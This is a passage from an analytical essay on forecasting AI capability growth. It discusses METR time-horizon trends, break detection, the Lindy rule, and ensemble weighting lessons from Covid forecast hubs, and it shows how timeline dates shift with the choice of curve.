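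A forecaster who reacts sooner risks a false alarm, and METR's own series recently produced one. The table lists the record-setting models in METR's January 2026 data and adds Claude Opus 4.6.

| Models compared | Horizon (minutes) | Days between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 60 to 121 | 51 | 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 121 to 214 | 113 | 137 days |
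| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 to 320 | 109 | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 320 to 719 | 73 | about 62 days |

METR published the first three rows' horizons on 29 January 2026. Anyone who calculated the doubling times that day would have seen them nearly quadruple in nine months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a week later, and the apparent slowdown disappeared. (The 719-minute estimate came after METR's software correction, which lowered recent horizons, so the jump from Opus 4.5 was, if anything, larger.)

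Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off between speed and false alarms in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They simulated benchmark scores for a world in which AI progress suddenly doubles in pace, fitted a line with one break to the resulting index, and raised an alarm if the slope increased by enough. With moderate noise, the alarm came within two or three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

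But the method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, and in up to 54% in the worst settings. If a speed-up is under way in one period out of ten and the method detects every one, only about 23% of its alarms are correct. When Ho and colleagues applied it to actual models, they found a break in spring 2024 with a slope 1.95 times the old one, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. They tested only speed-ups. Halving a slope changes it by half as much as doubling it does, so a slowdown of that size should take longer to detect at the same noise level.

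Stricter tests take longer to detect a break in the trend. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' judgement about research experiments, looks for a break at each model's release date but requires at least three models on either side. If frontier models appear every two months, this rule delays any test for a new break by four to six months. In October 2026, the study dated a break to December 2025. One of its measures had doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5 months) afterwards.

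Access to a company's confidential evidence does not remove the uncertainty. A year after Anthropic's progress sped up, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of that evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

### The Lindy rule

If forecasters can't see a turning point coming, they might estimate how likely one is from the age of the trend. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed that people who know nothing else about a trend should default to Lindy's law and expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He gives the example of a passer-by reading signs at two geysers. An eruption within the hour is unlikely at the one that last erupted 100,000 years ago, but likely at the one that last erupted ten minutes ago.

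The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is a years old. It will end within s years only if more than a/(a + s) of its life has already passed. The share that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so

chance of ending within s years = s/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Setting s equal to a gives one half, so the median remaining life is another seven years. (The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends last extremely long.)

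The answer depends heavily on the start date. Starting in 2017, which Alexander also considers, makes the trend nine years old and the chance 18%. But he also says to measure the trend's age from when it last changed shape. The pace of AI progress last changed across the industry in 2024, about two years before he wrote, which gives 50%. A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing what counts as the same trend. The rule also doesn't distinguish speed-ups from slowdowns, so the 22% covers both.

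Estimating when a trend will end from its age also assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend, which is doubtful. People tend to ask whether a trend will end when something has made them wonder, such as a strain on budgets or an odd data point. World population shows how badly the rule can fail. By 1960, its hyperbolic growth had lasted about 260 years, so the rule would have given about a 1% chance that it would end within three years. The growth rate peaked in 1963. This is one example picked with hindsight, and 1% events sometimes happen, but demographers could have studied birth rates instead of relying on the trend's age.

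The most serious objection to the Lindy rule is that it implies a trend becomes less likely to break as it ages. A model in which breaks occur at a constant rate of one every eight years gives the same 22% chance of a break within two years, but over ten years it gives 71%, compared with 59% under the Lindy rule. For a trend that uses up something finite, the risk should rise with age. Each year that AI spending triples brings it closer to the size of the world economy, so a long run of growth is partly a reason to expect the trend to end sooner.

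Alexander anticipates much of this. He calls the 2019 start date somewhat arbitrary, says he doesn't know what the assumed distribution means for AI, and thinks it best to understand the process behind a trend. He wants to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who is sure that AI progress will stop before some dangerous level must either offer a model of why or explain why the default doesn't apply. The rule works well against that kind of certainty, but it is a poor source of a probability for a forecaster who knows anything about the inputs.

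### Watching the inputs

Epidemic forecasters did better when they had an earlier signal. Most teams' forecasts of Covid deaths beat the baseline, while most teams' state-level forecasts of cases did not. Deaths follow reported cases by some weeks, and Lopez and colleagues think one reason for the difference is that the death models could use case reports. For AI capability, the nearest equivalents to case reports are the computing power labs use, the money they spend and the data centres under construction. Data centres take a long time to build, so a slowdown in construction could be visible before it affects any AI model.

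*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect the time horizon. In its model, the horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Since both the horizon and computing power have grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If growth in computing power halves, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from four months to eight. The paper assumes that AI systems won't improve algorithms fast enough to make up for the slowdown, but calls this assumption contestable.

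Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest a milder effect. They put frontier progress at 0.55 units a year on their scale and attribute about 0.3 of that to better algorithms, which would continue if the computing power used for training stopped growing. Halving the remaining 0.25 would leave about 77% of the old pace, or a doubling time of 5.2 months. The shortfall would then take about 18 months to reach one doubling, more than twice as long as in the earlier calculation. The disagreement is about whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without ever more computing power for experiments. The evidence is thin, since Ho and colleagues put the algorithms' share anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

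Knowing that an input has changed helps more with dating a turning point than with estimating its size. The Spanish government knew exactly when its lockdown began, but nobody knew for weeks whether it was strict enough to stop the epidemic. Forecasts based on inputs can also predict a turning point too early. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November 2026. If growth in computing power halves, a forecaster can put a break in the curve at once instead of waiting eight months for the horizon data. The slope after the break remains uncertain, so the forecast has to allow for doubling times of both five and eight months.

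## Combining several curves into one forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which of several curves is right can keep them all and combine their forecasts. Statisticians call the result an ensemble. In the simplest kind, the forecaster gives each curve k a weight wₖ, makes the weights add up to 1, and calculates

p(outcome) = w₁·p₁(outcome) + w₂·p₂(outcome) + …

where pₖ(outcome) is the probability of the outcome according to curve k. If an exponential implies a 10% chance of a one-month time horizon by some date and a hyperbola implies 50%, equal weights give 30%.

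### Choosing the weights

Equal weighting gives each of K curves a weight of 1/K. The median instead takes the middle forecast and ignores how far away the extreme ones are. Neither method requires the true curve to be among the candidates or weights to be estimated from scarce data. But both depend heavily on which curves the analyst includes.

Akaike weights use the AIC scores described earlier. If Δₖ is the gap between curve k's AIC and the lowest AIC,

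wₖ = exp(−Δₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

A curve whose AIC is 2 points above the best curve's gets 37% of the best curve's weight, and a curve 10 points above gets 0.7%. AIC estimates which candidate is closest to the truth, so the true curve doesn't have to be among the candidates.

Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by the probability that it is the true one, given the data:

wₖ = p(Mₖ | y) ∝ p(y | Mₖ) · p(Mₖ)

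Here p(Mₖ) is the probability the analyst assigned to curve k before seeing the data, and p(y | Mₖ) measures how well the curve predicted the data y, averaged over its possible parameters. If the prior probabilities are equal, exp(−Δₖ/2) calculated from BIC gives roughly the same weights.

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one candidate is true. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) distinguishes three situations. A set of candidates is "closed" if it includes the true process, "complete" if the true process is conceivable but too complex to include, and "open" if nobody can conceive of the true process well enough to write it down. (Statisticians don't fully agree on how to define the last two.) Bayesian model averaging suits a closed set. In the other two situations, it eventually puts all the weight on the single closest candidate as data accumulate,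 according to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). Analysts can assume that one candidate is true without noticing, because standard software gives every candidate the same prior probability by default, as *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out.

The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak shows how much BIC weights can change when one curve is added. With the four original curves, the Gompertz gets 84% of the weight, the restricted Richards curve 16%, and the other two almost none, so the ensemble forecasts about 3,500 cases in total. When the unrestricted Richards curve is added, it gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the forecast rises to over 24,000.

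Stacking chooses the weights that make the combination, rather than any single curve, predict best. The analyst makes leave-one-out predictions with every curve (y₋ᵢ is the data without observation yᵢ) and finds the weights that maximize

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) )

A version of stacking for point forecasts minimizes the squared error instead. Suppose one curve is always 10 units too high and another always 12 units too low. With enough data, Bayesian model averaging would put all the weight on the curve that is 10 too high. Stacking on squared error would give that curve 55% and the other 45%, and the errors would cancel. With stacking, adding a copy of a curve splits that curve's weight and leaves the forecast unchanged.

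Stacking can combine curves even when none of them is the true model. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives it a Bayesian justification in M-complete settings, although the argument doesn't carry over fully to M-open ones. But stacking needs held-out data that resemble the future. Such data are scarce for AI, as they were in Epoch AI's backtest, and a curve that does well one or two doublings ahead may do badly ten doublings ahead.

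The true model of AI trends is not among the candidate curves, because nobody thinks that capability exactly follows a quadratic or a power law. Weights based on fit also exaggerate small differences. Moss, for example, treated the four growth curves as tied, although their leave-one-out scores spanned about six points. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so weights proportional to the probabilities would give the best curve about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of the worst. With METR's older data included, the ratio would be about 20.

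The weight of a curve with a ceiling is the hardest to estimate because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, data with no sign of levelling off can't show when or whether growth will stop. The forecaster must therefore set that weight by judgement about inputs such as chips and money.

### How combined forecasts did in the pandemic

The largest public test of ensembles is the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, the CDC's collection of forecasts. Its organizers combined the teams' forecasts every week, and the CDC published the result. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and October 2021.

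They used the weighted interval score, which penalizes both wide intervals and misses. For a single interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval. A 50% interval of 40 to 60 deaths scores 20 for its width. If 30 people die, the outcome is 10 below the interval, which adds 4 × 10 for a total of 60. The weighted score averages over many intervals, and lower is better. The table divides each model's score by that of the no-change baseline, after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts.

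| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best single model, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every state and territory. It ranked in the top half of models for more than three quarters of outcomes, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model.

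The organizers first averaged the forecasts, then switched to the median in July 2020 because a single faulty forecast can badly distort an average. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a backlog of deaths all at once, and models' forecasts for the state then differed by several orders of magnitude.

Results from Europe were similar. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) combined up to 15 models in early 2021 using the median, the mean, and weights inversely proportional to recent error. All three ensembles did very well compared with single models. But the median ensemble, like most models, did not predict the rebound in cases in March 2021, when the Alpha variant took over.

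### Weights trained on past performance

An analyst with a long record of scored forecasts can give more weight to models that have done well recently. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on the Hub's data with weights of the form

wₖ = exp(−θ·sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·sⱼ)

where sₖ is model k's relative score over the previous 12 weeks. The parameter θ sets how strongly the weights favour good scores, and θ = 0 gives equal weights. Each week they chose the θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks and kept only the ten best models. After developing the method, they fixed their choices in May 2021 and tested them on new forecasts. The table shows which method had the lower error.

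| Forecasts | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, development, to April 2021 | trained weights | trained weights |
| US, new forecasts, May 2021 to March 2022 | trained weights | simple median |
| Europe, new forecasts, May 2021 to March 2022 | simple median | simple median |

Trained weights worked for forecasting US COVID deaths because a few models were consistently good, but for cases the best model kept changing. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained ensemble then gave it more weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave. The best weights in hindsight changed so much from week to week that one month's weights were a poor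 guide to the next month's.

Capping any single model's weight at 20% to 30% greatly reduced the error in case forecasts, mostly around peaks. Ray and colleagues found the cap by testing several on past data, so the gain may be smaller on new data. The Hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022.

In Europe, about half of the models covered only a few countries, so the trained ensembles for some countries contained only a few of the ten selected models. This may explain why trained weights did badly there even for deaths.

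An AI forecaster who trains weights on recent performance would face the same problem as people forecasting cases. Accelerating curves did well in Epoch AI's backtest because progress sped up in 2024. Weights based on such a backtest would favour accelerating curves most strongly just after a speed-up, whether or not another followed.

Not all the evidence is against performance weights. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) compared three ensembles of four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 49 states during 2021. One was the CDC's median. The other two pooled the models' probability distributions, one with equal weights and one with more weight on models whose intervals were accurate and narrow. For each state, the paper tested whether outcomes fell between the forecast's quantiles as often as they should. At the 5% level,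 a perfectly calibrated forecast would fail this test in two or three states by chance.

| Ensemble | States where it failed the test |
|---|---|
| Performance weights | 0 of 49 |
| CDC median | 12 of 49 |
| Equal weights, pooled distributions | almost three quarters |

The performance-weighted ensemble's perfect record probably overstates its reliability. Colonna and colleagues appear to have calculated its weights from the same weeks they used to test it, whereas Ray and colleagues used only data available at the time of each forecast. It also had the least precise central forecasts of the three. But the failure of equal weights shows that pooling many models does not guarantee accurate intervals. The test penalizes intervals that are too wide or too narrow, and pooling models that disagree strongly can make them too wide.

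### Curves that fit alike and forecast different directions

The Hub's ensembles combined very different models from many teams. In *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* (2022), Chowell, Dahal and colleagues combined close variants of one model, which is more like an AI forecaster fitting several curves to one series. They modeled US Covid deaths as either one S-curve or the sum of two overlapping S-curves, with the second starting once the first's cumulative total passed a threshold. They varied the threshold to produce different versions of the model, then ranked these by AICc, a form of AIC corrected for small samples.

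The best-ranked versions fitted past data almost equally well but often produced different forecasts. On 20 April 2020, for example, the top version forecast falling deaths over the next 30 days, while the second forecast a plateau.

Chowell and colleagues then combined the best two, three or four versions and made 98 weekly forecasts up to February 2022. They tried both Akaike weights and weights proportional to 1/AICc. The table gives the results for the 30-day forecasts.

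| Forecast | Error, weights from 1/AICc | Coverage of 95% interval | Error, Akaike weights | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top version alone | 421 | 82% | 421 | 82% |
| Best two | 383 | 87% | 415 | 83% |
| Best three | 383 | 88% | 415 | 83% |
| Best four | 378 | 88% | 414 | 83% |

Combining four versions reduced the error by 10% with weights from 1/AICc but by less than 2% with Akaike weights, probably because 1/AICc gives nearly equal weights. For two curves with AICc scores of 1,000 and 1,010, the weights from 1/AICc are 50.2% and 49.8%. The Akaike weights are 99.3% and 0.7%, which is almost the same as using only the first curve.

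Weights based on 1/AICc have little theoretical justification. In this study, measuring deaths in thousands would have shifted every AICc score by the same amount, which would have altered these weights but not Akaike weights. The success of the 1/AICc weights is therefore better evidence for weighting the curves nearly equally than for this formula. The study also covers deaths in only one country, and the researchers fitted the curves to smoothed data.

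### Why combining helps and what it can't fix

If f̄ is the weighted average of the forecasts fₖ and y is the outcome, then

(f̄ − y)² = Σ wₖ(fₖ − y)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)²

When several curves' forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the result equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The averaged forecast therefore never has a larger squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, and averaging reduces error most when the forecasts disagree. Suppose two curves forecast time horizons of 20 and 40 hours, and the outcome is 35. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125, while the averaged forecast of 30 has a squared error of 25. If the curves had forecast 20 and 24 hours, both too low, averaging them would reduce the squared error only from 173 to 169.

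Covid models shared many errors. The death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues scored, like the case forecasts, were generally too low in rising waves and too high in falling ones. The ensemble's forecasts had the same bias, and its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in the North Dakota and Florida waves that the study examined.

Combining the forecasts also preserved the models' overconfidence. The Hub took the median of the models' forecasts at each probability level, so its interval was usually about as wide as the typical model's. In Colonna and colleagues' analysis, 16 of 22 models failed the calibration test in a typical state, mostly because their intervals were too narrow. A combined interval of typical width will therefore tend to be too narrow as well.

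Curves fitted to METR's series probably share more errors than the Covid models did, because they all rely on the same tasks and the same estimates of how long people take. An ensemble of smooth curves also leaves out the possibility of a future break in the trend unless the analyst adds it. Moss says the intervals for each curve are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact, and pooling the curves doesn't correct this.

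### Averaging curves and pooling probabilities

An analyst can combine curves either before or after allowing for uncertainty, and the results can differ greatly. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* (Chowell and Luo, 2021) compared both approaches using three S-curves. One method averaged the curves and then added random noise. The other picked one curve at random for each time point, with probabilities equal to the curves' weights, and added noise around that curve.

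Suppose two equally weighted curves forecast 100 and 300 cases, with noise whose variance equals the expected count. Averaging gives 200 cases with a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14. Picking a curve at random also gives 200 on average, but the variance is

200 + (100² + 300²)/2 − 200² = 10,200

which is a standard deviation of about 101. The first method produces a narrow interval around 200, a number that neither curve forecasts, while the second keeps the disagreement in the interval.

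In 20-day forecasts of simulated epidemics, the second method's 95% intervals covered 92.3% of outcomes, compared with 53.3% for the first. It also had the best coverage in seven of eight real outbreaks, including SARS and Covid, although individual curves often had better central forecasts. To forecast AI dates, the analyst should pick one curve at random for each simulation and use it for every month. If the curve were redrawn each month, the simulated horizon would jump between curves and cross the threshold as soon as one month happened to use the fastest curve.

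### Pooling the dates of a 125-year horizon

Dates from different curves can't always be averaged, because a logistic curve may never reach the threshold. The analyst can average probabilities instead, by calculating each curve's probability of having crossed the threshold by a given date and taking the weighted average. The pooled median is the date when this average reaches 50%.

For example, Moss's average dates for crossing the 125-year horizon were July 2032 for the straight line, December 2029 for the quadratic and June 2030 for the power law, while the S-curve almost never crossed. Moss published only averages and 95% intervals, so the calculation below assumes that the S-curve never crosses and that the date for each of the other three curves is normally distributed, with the published average and a standard deviation equal to the interval's width divided by 3.92. The standard deviations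 are 0.59 years for the straight line, 0.94 for the quadratic and 1.04 for the power law.

By mid-November 2030, the chance of having crossed is 0.3% for the straight line, 83.9% for the quadratic and 65.9% for the power law. These average 50%, so the pooled median for the three curves is November 2030. If the S-curve is added and each curve has a weight of 25%, the first three chances must add up to 200% for the pooled chance to reach 50%. This moves the pooled median to around the start of November 2031, when those chances are 11.6%, 97.7% and 90.6%, in the same order.

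Moss's intervals extend further after the average than before it, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. Skewed distributions that match the averages and both ends of the intervals give medians of October 2030 and November 2031, so the normal approximation hardly matters here. The weight on the S-curve matters much more. The next table divides the remaining weight equally among the three rising curves.

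| Weight on the S-curve | Pooled median date |
|---|---|
| 0% | November 2030 |
| 10% | March 2031 |
| 25% | November 2031 |
| 40% | July 2032 |
| 50% or more | never |

A forecaster whose median covers only the cases in which the threshold is reached should say so. With a 25% weight on the S-curve, that median is November 2030, the same as if the forecaster had ignored the S-curve.

Pooling also gives a wider interval than averaging dates. For the three rising curves, the pooled 95% interval runs from about mid-2028 to mid-2033, or five years. Averaging the ends of the three intervals gives August 2029 to January 2033, or 3.4 years. The Hub's method takes the median date at each probability level, which here reproduces the power law's forecast because its date is always the middle of the three. If the S-curve is included as a fourth forecast of "never", the Hub's method gives a central date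 in mid-2031 and an interval that ends in mid-2033, which leaves out the 25% chance of never crossing.

Weighting the four curves equally is also a problem because two of them are similar. The quadratic and the power law are both superexponential and cross the threshold only six months apart on average. Together they get half the weight, although no evidence favours superexponential growth over the alternatives. The table compares these weights with ones that give the same weight to each type of growth, and with those of a person in Moss's post who believes in superexponential growth but has no preference between the two versions.

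| Weights | Line | Quadratic | Power law | S-curve | Pooled median | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each curve | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | November 2031 | 39% |
| Equal for each type | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% | July 2032 | 26% |
| Superexponential only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | March 2030 | 78% |

The choice of candidates is often somewhat arbitrary. Moss called the quadratic an arbitrary choice and included the S-curve "because, well, why not?" Weighting the eight curves in Epoch AI's backtest equally would give five eighths of the total weight to curves that can accelerate smoothly and none to a curve with a ceiling. Ray and colleagues suggest sorting similar models into groups and including one representative of each, though they had not yet tested this. Grouping still requires judgement, since a forecaster could reasonably treat an exponential as a mild case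 of the power law and get a different forecast.

### Whether one forecast hides the disagreement

Critics of pooling can object that it hides the information readers most need. None of the four curves has a central date in 2031, yet their equally weighted median falls there. Someone preparing for a very capable AI would plan differently for 2030, for 2032 and for never, and a plan for November 2031 might suit none of these. The same issue arose in April 2020, when the second-ranked sub-epidemic curve forecast a plateau in deaths. A hospital needed to know that deaths might stay on a plateau, but blending that forecast with a decline would have shown a slower decline that neither curve predicted.

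A defender of pooling can reply that readers who see only separate curves still have to weight them, perhaps by choosing the one they find most plausible or the one that suits them. Many decisions also depend on a combined probability. For example, a government deciding whether a safety programme must be ready by the end of 2030 needs to know the chance that it will be needed by then. That chance is 39% with equal weights on the four curves, but ranges from almost zero to 87% across the individual curves.

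The objection is strongest against publishing a single median or an average of the curves, and weaker against a pooled distribution, where disagreement shows up as a wide interval and a stated chance that the capability never arrives. But a wide interval doesn't show whether the curves disagree with each other or are each uncertain. Better evidence about the growth law would reduce disagreement between curves, while more precise measurements would mainly narrow each curve's own interval. The Covid hubs published the teams' forecasts alongside the ensemble. An AI forecaster can likewise list each curve's date and weight next to the pooled result, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

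## How much the chosen curve moves AI timelines

A forecaster can measure how much the choice of curve matters by changing the curve, keeping the data, starting level and threshold fixed, and noting how far the forecast date moves. The forecaster can then return to the first curve and vary each of the other inputs in turn, over a range that the evidence allows. Comparing the shifts shows which disagreement deserves the most work. That depends mainly on how far away the threshold is.

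### A worked example from November 2026

In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 more doublings, and reaching 125 working years (about 250,000 hours) would take 13.2. The table shows how many months it would take to reach these two horizons and a working year (2,000 hours). It uses the earlier formula for the length of n doublings, with 3.6 months for the next doubling and d again the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before. It also includes two logistic curves that start from the same level and pace.

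| Curve | One working month | One working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 (superexponential) | 8.7 | 17 | 27 |
| d = 1 (exponential) | 9.5 | 22 | 47 |
| d = 1.1 (slower than exponential) | 10.3 | 29 | 90 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 10.0 | never | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | never | never | never |

Under the three values of d, the forecast dates for a one-month horizon all fall in August or September 2027, within seven weeks of each other. The dates for a 125-year horizon are February 2029, November 2030 and June 2034. A ceiling of 1,000 hours delays the one-month horizon by only two weeks, but on that curve AI never reaches a one-year horizon.

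The reason is that the effect of d accumulates. Compared with an exponential, the second doubling is shorter by (1 − d)·T, where T is the length of the next doubling. The third is shorter by about twice that, the fourth by about three times, and so on. Adding these up gives

shift ≈ T · (1 − d) · n(n − 1)/2

The last factor is 2.1 for the month and 80 for the 125 years, so a threshold five times as many doublings away is about 37 times as sensitive to d. (The approximation is good only while the shift is small. Over 13 doublings it gives 29 months in either direction, whereas the table shows 20 months earlier and 43 later.)

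The next table varies the other inputs while keeping the exponential.

| Input | Range | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, for comparison | d from 0.9 to 1.1 | 8.7 to 10.3 months | 27 to 90 months |
| Starting level | 2.3 times higher to 2.3 times lower | 5.1 to 13.8 months | 43 to 52 months |
| Doubling time | 89 to 196 days | 7.7 to 17 months | 39 to 85 months |

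The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's estimate of the effect of a systematic error in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise horizons by 28–47% and bring every date forward by one to two months. The error on a single model can be larger. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

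The doubling times are METR's January estimates for models since 2024 and since 2019. The slow end is hard to defend after a year of faster growth. At the 131-day doubling time estimated for models since 2023, reaching 125 years would take 57 months, so a realistic range is 39 to 57 months.

The starting level and the doubling time both matter far more than d for the one-month horizon, but the curve's form matters most for the 125-year horizon, even before the forecaster considers a ceiling.

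Varying one input at a time can miss interactions, so a forecaster should test the starting level under each form of the curve. At d = 0.9, a starting level 2.3 times too high or too low moves the 125-year date by only about a month, because it adds or removes doublings at the end, when each takes about a month. At d = 1.1, the same error moves the date by 14 or 15 months.

### Published forecasts that depend on d

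Anyone can change d in the public version of the AI Futures Project's timelines model. The table gives the date the model produces for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's builders chose the fast settings by hand to produce a takeoff in 2027.

| Settings | d | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.92 | July 2034 |
| Default | 1 | after 2045 |
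| Fast | 0.85 | December 2027 |
| Fast | 1 | November 2034 |

With d at 1, the fast settings give a date four months later than the default settings with d at 0.92. This small increase in d therefore delays the date by more than the other fast settings bring it forward.

The January 2026 note for METR criticised the model for this sensitivity, which could shift the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder by 22 years. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.

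The model's builders had faced a similar objection to their first version, released in April 2025. That version extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", which *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected to how the model handled superexponential growth. One of the builders conceded that making each doubling 10% shorter was crude, and that it would have been better to give the trend a chance of turning superexponential after each doubling. But the builder still thought it reasonable to give superexponential growth a substantial probability, and said it wasn't obvious whether the model made it too fast or too slow. The builder also defended the model against the complaint that it was too complicated, because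 they thought it important to make a best guess about every factor that matters.

This defence is partly right, because a forecaster who extends a plain exponential has also chosen a value for d. But it supports spreading probability over several values of d, and readers then need to see the date that each value gives.

The steepest early version did badly on its first test. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027*, the scenario published with the model, reached a time horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest 50% horizon at that point, managed about 27 minutes at 80%, so the line was about three doublings too high.

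Kwa (2026) proposed a way around d in his February note for METR, which drops time horizons entirely. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v · (ln(C·S) − ln E))

C is computing power, S is software efficiency, E is the level of C·S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do. In January 2026 Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa then varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others from their assumed ranges. The date depended most on v and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, but it passed 2036 only when both were unfavourable or v was near its slowest assumed value.

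The spread is smaller partly because of what the model leaves out. Kwa assumed a logistic form, no superexponential growth and no point at which AI does everything, so varying the parameters can't show how much those assumptions matter. He also thinks a backtest is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The threshold matters too. With the January growth rates, C·S rises about 13-fold a year, and at the middle of Kwa's range for v, moving from 90% to 99% automation alone would take about 2.7 years.

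The AI Futures Project also reduced its dependence on d. In August Lifland and colleagues combined their preferred method, coding uplift, with one based on time horizons and one based on the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder and became somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

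The forecast changed again on 10 November 2026, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
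| Exponential in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now all of them think it likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The methods use a straight line, an exponential and a model with feedback, yet their dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, as we would expect from the worked example when the threshold is close.

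The closeness of the dates doesn't make them certain, since several methods rely on the same company's progress. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the key evidence behind its report is confidential. Uncertainty about the current pace and about what counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher probably matters more here than the form of the curve.

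### Thresholds, reliability and real work

The threshold is often as uncertain as the curve. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one year. They also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, and Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from three years to one makes the forecast date earlier by 2.9 months at d = 0.9, 5.7 months at d = 1 and 10.6 months at d = 1.1.

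A horizon of several years is also hard to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do months-long projects together. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone. No task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the data can't determine which meaning is right. Reasonable extensions of the suite could produce quite different trends.

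Reliability shifts the dates as well. In METR's formula, an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length

t₈₀ = h · exp(−ln 4/β)

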